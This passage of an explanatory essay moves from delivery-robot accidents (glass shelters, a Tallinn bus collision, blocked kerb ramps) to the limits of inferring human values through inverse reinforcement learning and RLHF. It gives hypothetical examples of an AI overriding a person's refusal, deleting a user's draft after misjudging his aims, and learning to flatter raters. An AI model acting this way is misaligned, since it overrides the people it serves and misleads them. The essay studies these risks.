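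### Glass, traffic lights and fleets

The two bus-shelter crashes in Chicago happened because the robots had trouble detecting glass. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said three sensors on his company's robot failed at once. He compared the design to layers of Swiss cheese, in which one layer normally covers the holes in another.

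But the layers can fail together, much as a camera that misses a child in one picture is likely to miss the same child in the next. Clean glass, for example, is hard for both cameras and laser scanners to detect because light goes through it. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which would fail under different conditions because sound doesn't pass through glass the same way. Serve's immediate fix was to slow its robots near bus shelters.

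Two days later, a Coco robot crashed into a shelter's glass, which was hard for it to detect in poor light. A remote operator had steered it through the shelter to get round a post, which the company has since told its operators never to do. Nobody was hurt in either crash, but Josh Robertson, a resident who had started a petition to pause the city's trial, pointed out that someone could have been standing behind the glass.

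Neither crash involved a wrong forecast of a person's movement, and the blocked pavement in Chicago probably didn't either. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), a woman out for a run filmed a cluster of Coco robots in her way, and the company said a "deployment error" had made several of them reroute at the same time as they left their station. Each robot could have predicted the runner's movement perfectly and still been blocked by the others, a kind of failure that a test with one robot can't reveal.

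In Tallinn, a Starship delivery robot misread a traffic light and entered a crossing against a red signal at about 6 pm on a Monday. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine were injured, according to the municipal transport company. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, says Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Starship rerouted its robots while it investigated.

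A robot crossing at a traffic light doesn't normally need to predict whether a bus will stop, but it does if it misreads the light. A pedestrian who misreads the light will often notice the bus and step back, so the misreading explains why the robot started to cross but not why it failed to give way.

The robot also could not have been tracking the injured passengers, who were inside a vehicle and were hurt by the braking. Software that measures safety by the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian would not record their injuries.

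The two companies disagree about what the robot did after the collision. The transport company said that it left before the police arrived. Starship said its data showed that the robot was at the roadside, out of the way of traffic, for several minutes. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that Andrei Novikov, a member of the transport company's board, said police would have to establish what happened.

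### Animals and protesters

Robots sometimes encounter things they were not built to recognise. MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve, told a conference about a robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat. Fortune (2025) describes this as a rare case that the training data had not covered. Freezing was harmless there but would be less so in the middle of a crossing.

People sometimes block robots on purpose, as the children in the Japanese mall did. In October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, after she stood in front of a delivery robot. According to Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, she had made a habit of this and intends to do it again.

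Inferring her aim correctly wouldn't help the robot much. The robot in the mall could escape by moving towards adults, but here an adult is in the way. This robot could take another street or call an operator. Predicting her next step can't settle whether it should be on the pavement at all, which is for the city to decide.

### Pedestrians who cannot simply step aside

Much of the help that people give robots depends on those people being able to see and move easily. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer who uses a guide dog, describes meeting a robot that stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. She waited for it to recognise a pedestrian and move away, but it did not move.

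A sighted person can look at a robot, judge that it has stopped, and choose a side to pass on. Someone who can't see the robot gets no such cue from its stopping, or from steering meant to show where it is going. Serve Robotics therefore has its robots make sounds, developed with input from blind people, so that listeners can locate them. Some deafblind people wouldn't hear those sounds, so the robot has to avoid them without their help.

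A robot that measures its distance from a person's body may also misjudge how much room it has left someone with a white cane, which sweeps from side to side well ahead of its user. The robot may already be within the cane's reach. Prams cause the same problem. Suppose a tracker follows a mother but not her pram, whose front is 1.1 m ahead of the centre of her body. A robot that stops 1.2 m in front of that centre, at the edge of Hall's personal zone, is 10 cm from the pram.

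A robot that isn't moving can also block wheelchair users. Girma mentions Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair and was crossing a road when she found a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp, her only way back onto the pavement. Someone on foot would have stepped up the kerb beside it, perhaps without noticing the problem.

Robots and wheelchair users are likely to meet on ramps. Serve Robotics' *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone* notes that delivery robots use the same ramps as wheelchairs and prams, and presents this as an example of design for disabled people that benefits everybody. But ramps are narrow, and only some of their users have another route. Serve Robotics' robots slow down when uncertainty or foot traffic increases, which makes a collision less likely but keeps a robot on the ramp for longer. A better rule would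 be for robots to wait until the ramp is clear before entering it, and never to stop on it.

Part of the cause may be that the training data included too few disabled people, since predictors do worse with kinds of people who were rare in their recordings. However, Serve says it designs and tests its robots to move safely around wheelchairs and similar devices. A robot could also predict a wheelchair's path perfectly and still block the ramp if its planner treated all pavement as equally good for stopping.

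Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and Serve promised to improve its navigation. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco is instead sending data on pavement obstacles to BlindSquare, an app for blind users. This could help people who have the app, but it doesn't make the robot any better at giving way to them.

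### How often does this happen?

Starship has completed more than 9 million deliveries, according to Enterprise Estonia, a government agency that promotes Estonian business. If the Tempe and Tallinn incidents were the only ones that caused injuries, the rate would be about one injury incident per 4.5 million deliveries. The true rate may be higher, because there may be incidents not described here and newspapers probably don't report many minor injuries. If they reported one injury incident in twenty, the true rate would be about one per 225,000 deliveries.

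Coco's figure has a similar problem. Carl Hansen, a vice president at the company, said its robots had covered more than a million delivery miles and that the shelter crash was the first incident of its kind. With one event in a million miles, the usual 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about one per 180,000 miles to one per 40 million. "Of its kind" also excludes every other way a robot can hit something.

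We can't use news reports to rank the companies or tell whether their robots are getting safer. More robots lead to more incidents even if each robot improves, and a viral video makes reporters look for similar stories. The reports also omit people who stepped into the road to get round a robot or stopped using a street.

Serve and Coco have about 100 robots between them in Chicago, and the city has added a category for robot complaints to its 311 line for city services. The pilot programme will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts. Complaints could reveal blocked ramps and near-misses that never made the news, but to calculate a complaint rate, the city would also need to know how far the robots drove and how many people they passed. The companies could supply the mileage and count sudden stops within about a metre of a person. Those stops would include many of the encounters in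 which a robot misread someone but nobody was hurt.

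## What do these failures imply for learning human values from behaviour?

A delivery robot guesses from a woman's steps whether she wants the door or the far end of the corridor. Some AI researchers want machines to learn what people value in much the same way, by watching what they do, because nobody knows how to write human values down as a formula. In both tasks, the person's aim is hidden, and the machine infers it from their visible actions using a model of human behaviour. If that model is wrong, the machine can reach a wrong conclusion even from accurate observations.

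Roboticists use inverse reinforcement learning to learn walkers' preferences, and it is also a leading proposal for learning human values. Both fields usually model people as Boltzmann-rational. Theorems about these methods apply whenever their conditions are met, whether the person is crossing a square or choosing a career. The robots' mishaps, however, are only analogous to failures in value learning. A robot that mistakes a boy's attempt to block it for a failed dodge shows how a model of human behaviour can mislead, but it is not evidence of how often a language model will misjudge its users.

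Predicting movement and learning values also use the inferred reward function differently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a machine that only has to copy someone's behaviour can use a reward function that doesn't match what the person really wants, but a machine meant to learn the person's preferences needs one that does. Predicting movement is closer to copying. If a robot correctly forecasts that a man will walk in the shade, it makes little difference whether it infers that he dislikes heat or likes trees.

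### One figure, five explanations

Suppose a woman often meets the same robot. Each time, she can pass close to it or take a wider path, which takes a second longer. She passes close in 80% of encounters, so the odds are 4 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In a Boltzmann model with two options, the log-odds equal β times the difference in reward:

β × (value of the saved second + interest in the robot − discomfort of being close) = 1.39

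| Explanation | β | Saved second | Interest | Discomfort | β × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hardly minds being close | 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.39 |
| She is in a hurry | 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| She is curious about the robot | 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 1.39 |
| She chooses unreliably | 0.1 | 15.00 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 |

A fifth explanation is that she often lacks room to keep her distance. Suppose there is no wider path in 75% of encounters, and she passes close in only a fifth of the others. She then passes close in 80% of all encounters (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80). When she has a choice, her log-odds of passing close are ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −1.39. A robot that overlooks the lack of room infers +1.39, a preference of the same strength in the opposite direction. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about which options a person had, and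 Skalse and Abate cite its finding that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

The robot can use any of the five explanations to predict how often she will pass close in the same corridor next week, but it needs the right one to decide whether to move over for her. Extra room would do almost nothing for her if she hardly minds passing close, but it would help her more if she is in a hurry and putting up with a good deal of discomfort to save a second.

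Changing the conditions can rule out some explanations. Suppose she passes close only half the time when the wider path adds half a second to her walk instead of a full second. If she isn't curious about the robot, she must dislike passing close as much as she dislikes a half-second delay, and a planner can use that figure. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

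More observations of this kind can't separate β from the rewards, as was also true of the weights learned from recorded walks. This does no harm when only one person is involved, since multiplying all her rewards by ten doesn't change which option she likes best, but it matters when a robot has to choose which of two people to inconvenience. The woman in the table's last row behaves identically to the woman in the first, although she has ten times as much at stake.

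### Values that fit any behaviour

All of this relied on the Boltzmann model describing her correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming a particular model of human behaviour. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into actions, including the person's skills, mistakes and biases. They also assumed the observer knew the person's behaviour perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

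Every reward function still fits the person's behaviour, because we can always assume a planner that produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward is. A woman who always keeps well clear of robots may value her space, or she may want to touch one and be very bad at getting near it. A robot with an average displacement error of zero couldn't tell which, because it would make the same forecast in both cases.

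Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She values nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
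- She values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she always makes the worst choice.

Each program is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the true explanation also adds little to the program's length and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who pursues its opposite and always fails.

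These results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that human biases are full of detail. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong, the sensible explanation would only tie with the absurd ones, so choosing the shortest explanation still wouldn't single it out.

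People nevertheless judge each other's aims constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Engineers supply such assumptions too. For example, an engineer who lists a shop's shelves as a customer's possible goals has ruled out the possibility that the customer is trying to avoid one of them.

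Some of these assumptions concern what should count as a person's real preference. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. A month later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. A good enough human model could predict both choices, but a machine that manages the person's money would still need another basis for deciding which one to respect.

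### How few assumptions are enough?

The money example comes from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who tried to have a machine learn people's biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They also describe a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If the machine's model of him allows only random mistakes, it can't infer whether he wanted to finish earlier or later than he did. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A machine that attributes his behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure may infer that he enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete his draft so he can enjoy writing it again.

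Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how the person plans, instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that people plan the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the machine already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Learning the planner sometimes worked better than relying on a wrong assumption about it. But the network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning. Shah and colleagues expect the approach to improve as such networks do, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea.

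Researchers can easily collect examples of walking in which the person's goal is known. They can ask volunteers to walk to a particular door, learn how people walk there, and use this to infer strangers' destinations. Few such tasks exist for values, because researchers cannot have a volunteer care more about her career than her sister just by asking. Shah and colleagues also accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A machine may therefore learn nothing about how a person handles money from data on how she walks.

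A machine can use evidence besides actions. Asking the woman in the corridor whether she was in a hurry would settle one of the five explanations. But interpreting answers also requires a model of how well people know themselves and what they are willing to admit. She could probably say whether she was late more reliably than how much personal space is worth to her. Using both answers and actions helps because they tend to mislead in different ways.

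### When the human model is slightly wrong

In practice, engineers will accept some assumptions and build a good but imperfect model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that the model can never be perfect, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They therefore derived exact conditions under which a person's behaviour can differ from each standard human model without making the inferred reward function wrong.

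Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging theorem shows that, for continuous choices such as how far from a robot to pass, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still produce a huge error in the inferred reward.

Suppose people who want space pass a robot at about 1 m, and people who don't care pass at about 40 cm. One woman wants space, but once in a thousand encounters she passes at 43.7 cm, accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. A model that leaves out this habit is still right about the other 999 encounters. But if the only encounter on record is one at exactly 43.7 cm, a robot using that model would infer that she doesn't care. A robot whose model included the habit would infer that she wants space, because people who don't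 care would almost never pass at so precise a distance.

Hong and colleagues' proof is contrived in the same way. It changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

The encouraging theorem rules out such oddities. It requires that the further a candidate reward is from the one that best fits the data, the more steeply the fit worsens, so that no distant reward can fit equally well. Then

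average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. With a model error of 0.01, the typical error in the reward is at most about 0.14 if c is 1, but this bound rises to about 1.4 if c is 0.01. In a corridor so narrow that everyone has to pass close, behaviour hardly depends on preferences, so c is near zero and the bound is too loose to be useful.

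Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward, using simulated grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played Lunar Lander, where the hidden reward was the position of the pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gradually changed the human model from near-perfect play to this network's play. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward.

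This is good news for engineers who improve their human models, but the game's hidden reward was a single number that the researchers already knew. They also assumed that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity in the 80% example. They warn that someone who relies on the guarantee when its condition doesn't hold could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

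A model of the wrong kind can harm inferences much more than a slightly inaccurate one. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares machines given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with machines that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person was short-sighted and went to a nearby reward because he couldn't see a more distant one. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats his route as evidence that the nearby reward is worth at least almost as much as the distant one.

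The two findings are compatible because treating a short-sighted man as far-sighted is a large error, though it may look small in a log of his movements. The wrong model can predict his route accurately as long as he keeps facing the same choice.

### Learning from people's ratings

Developers often train language models on people's opinions of answers instead of on observations of what people do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained on their choices. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, while keeping it close to a reference version.

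The standard reward model is the same two-option Boltzmann model. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's reward is higher by 1.39, the same figure as for the woman and the robot, and it is just as ambiguous. A may be more accurate, it may flatter the raters, or it may only sound more confident to raters who had no time to check it. It is also possible that 80% of the raters firmly want A and 20% firmly want B. Then nobody chose at random, and the reward model has turned a disagreement into a mild preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to pooling people's ratings because doing so hides how contested their values are.

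Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not the raters cared about it. The 20 cm discomfort threshold in some robots' rewards carries a similar risk, because a robot can satisfy it and still pass uncomfortably close. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports growing criticism of chatbots' habit of flattering users. We would expect this habit if raters reward flattery, but the habit alone doesn't prove that ratings cause it.

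Developers have an advantage over a robot because they choose what people compare. They can show raters two answers that differ only in that one is flattering, and measure how flattery affects the ratings. A robot can't ask a passer-by to repeat an encounter in a wider corridor to measure how the corridor's width affected their behaviour.

### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

A machine that can't be sure what someone values might still behave well if it takes its uncertainty into account. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues developed this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now call this kind of set-up an assistance game. The person and the machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the machine a reason to watch the person, ask questions and let the person stop it.

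Suppose a care-home robot is about to move a woman's walking frame away from her bed to clear the floor. Moving it is worth 10 points to her if she would rather have the space, and −20 if she needs the frame within reach. The robot estimates a 90% chance that she would rather have the space. Moving the frame without asking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average. Asking first, and moving it only if she agrees, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot should ask unless the interruption lowers that value by more than 2 points.

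If the robot is 99% sure, moving the frame at once is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 9.9. A half-point penalty for interrupting is now enough to stop it from asking.

The main objection is that this confidence may be mistaken. Perhaps the robot watched her for a week and never saw her use the frame, because she uses it only at night while the robot is charging. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing a 2017 study by Milli and colleagues, write that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

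An overconfident robot may even override a refusal. Suppose it assumes that she says no 90% of the time when she needs the frame, and 10% of the time by mistake when she doesn't. If she says no, the robot's confidence that she doesn't need the frame falls by Bayes' rule from 99% to 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.009) ≈ 92%, and moving the frame is still worth 7.5 points. If its confidence had started below about 95%, it would have accepted her answer.

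Engineers can give the robot a less confident starting estimate. They can also have it lower its confidence when a person surprises it, but this has no effect during a week in which she behaves as expected. The simplest remedy, and probably the safest, is to program the robot to accept a refusal whatever it believes. The robot then defers because of a rule rather than because it is uncertain.

### Instructions and shared norms

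Accepting a refusal doesn't require a theory of what the woman wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go much further, arguing that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems even if machines could infer them, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, can't always put those values on a single scale, and want different things in different contexts. They propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. A good carer, for example, leaves a walking frame within a resident's reach without first estimating the resident's reward function.

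In several of the failures on pavements and in airports, robots broke norms like this. A robot can keep off kerb ramps and stay out of queues without knowing what anyone there privately wants. But it still has to recognise a queue, which the airport's cleaning robots had trouble doing. Norms also differ from place to place.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines norms and instructions with inference. The October 2026 version has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Under the spec, models should also follow relevant social norms by default.

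But it doesn't replace inference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version therefore includes guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

The Model Spec also restricts what a model may do with its guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can tell a user that he may later regret an angry email, but he decides whether to send it. The care robot that overrode a refusal would have violated this principle. The Spec also directly requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down, regardless of how uncertain the model is.

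Written principles leave plenty to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Publishing principles also doesn't make a model follow them. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. When people negotiate standards, the outcome depends on who takes part. A delivery company and its customers could easily agree on rules for robots that suit them both but leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

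### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot can measure within seconds how wrong its forecast of someone's movement was, so researchers can train predictors on thousands of walks and set safety margins from past errors.

There is no such measurement for values. If a machine decides that a man values his career above his family and advises him accordingly, no sensor will later record how wrong it was. His complaints or regret would be useful evidence, but they may come years later. He may also be content only because following the advice has changed what he wants. A robot can also make its own forecast come true by blocking a woman's path, but that effect lasts only a few seconds.

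A robot can also usually stop while it gathers more information. Stopping made things worse for the man on the mobility scooter and for the woman who needed the kerb ramp, but in most places a stationary robot does little harm. When a decision depends on someone's values, waiting is often not so safe. Suppose a system helps a doctor choose between a treatment that prolongs a patient's life and one that eases her pain. If it waits until it is sure which the patient values more, she gets neither treatment in the meantime. The system can leave the decision to her if she is well enough to make it.

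The failures relevant to learning human values are those that come from the robot's model of people. For example, the robot may not include a boy's actual aim among the possibilities it considers, or it may be moved to another town and mistake people's ordinary way of queuing for hostility. A machine that isn't a robot could make either kind of mistake about people's values. The other failures don't have this implication, because a robot that drives into glass has a sensor problem, and a child hidden behind a parked car hasn't yet done anything to interpret.

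The robot has about two seconds to interpret the woman in the corridor, and it can't ask her anything. In one respect, this makes its job harder than that of a system that manages her money, which can ask what she wants and wait until the next day for an answer.
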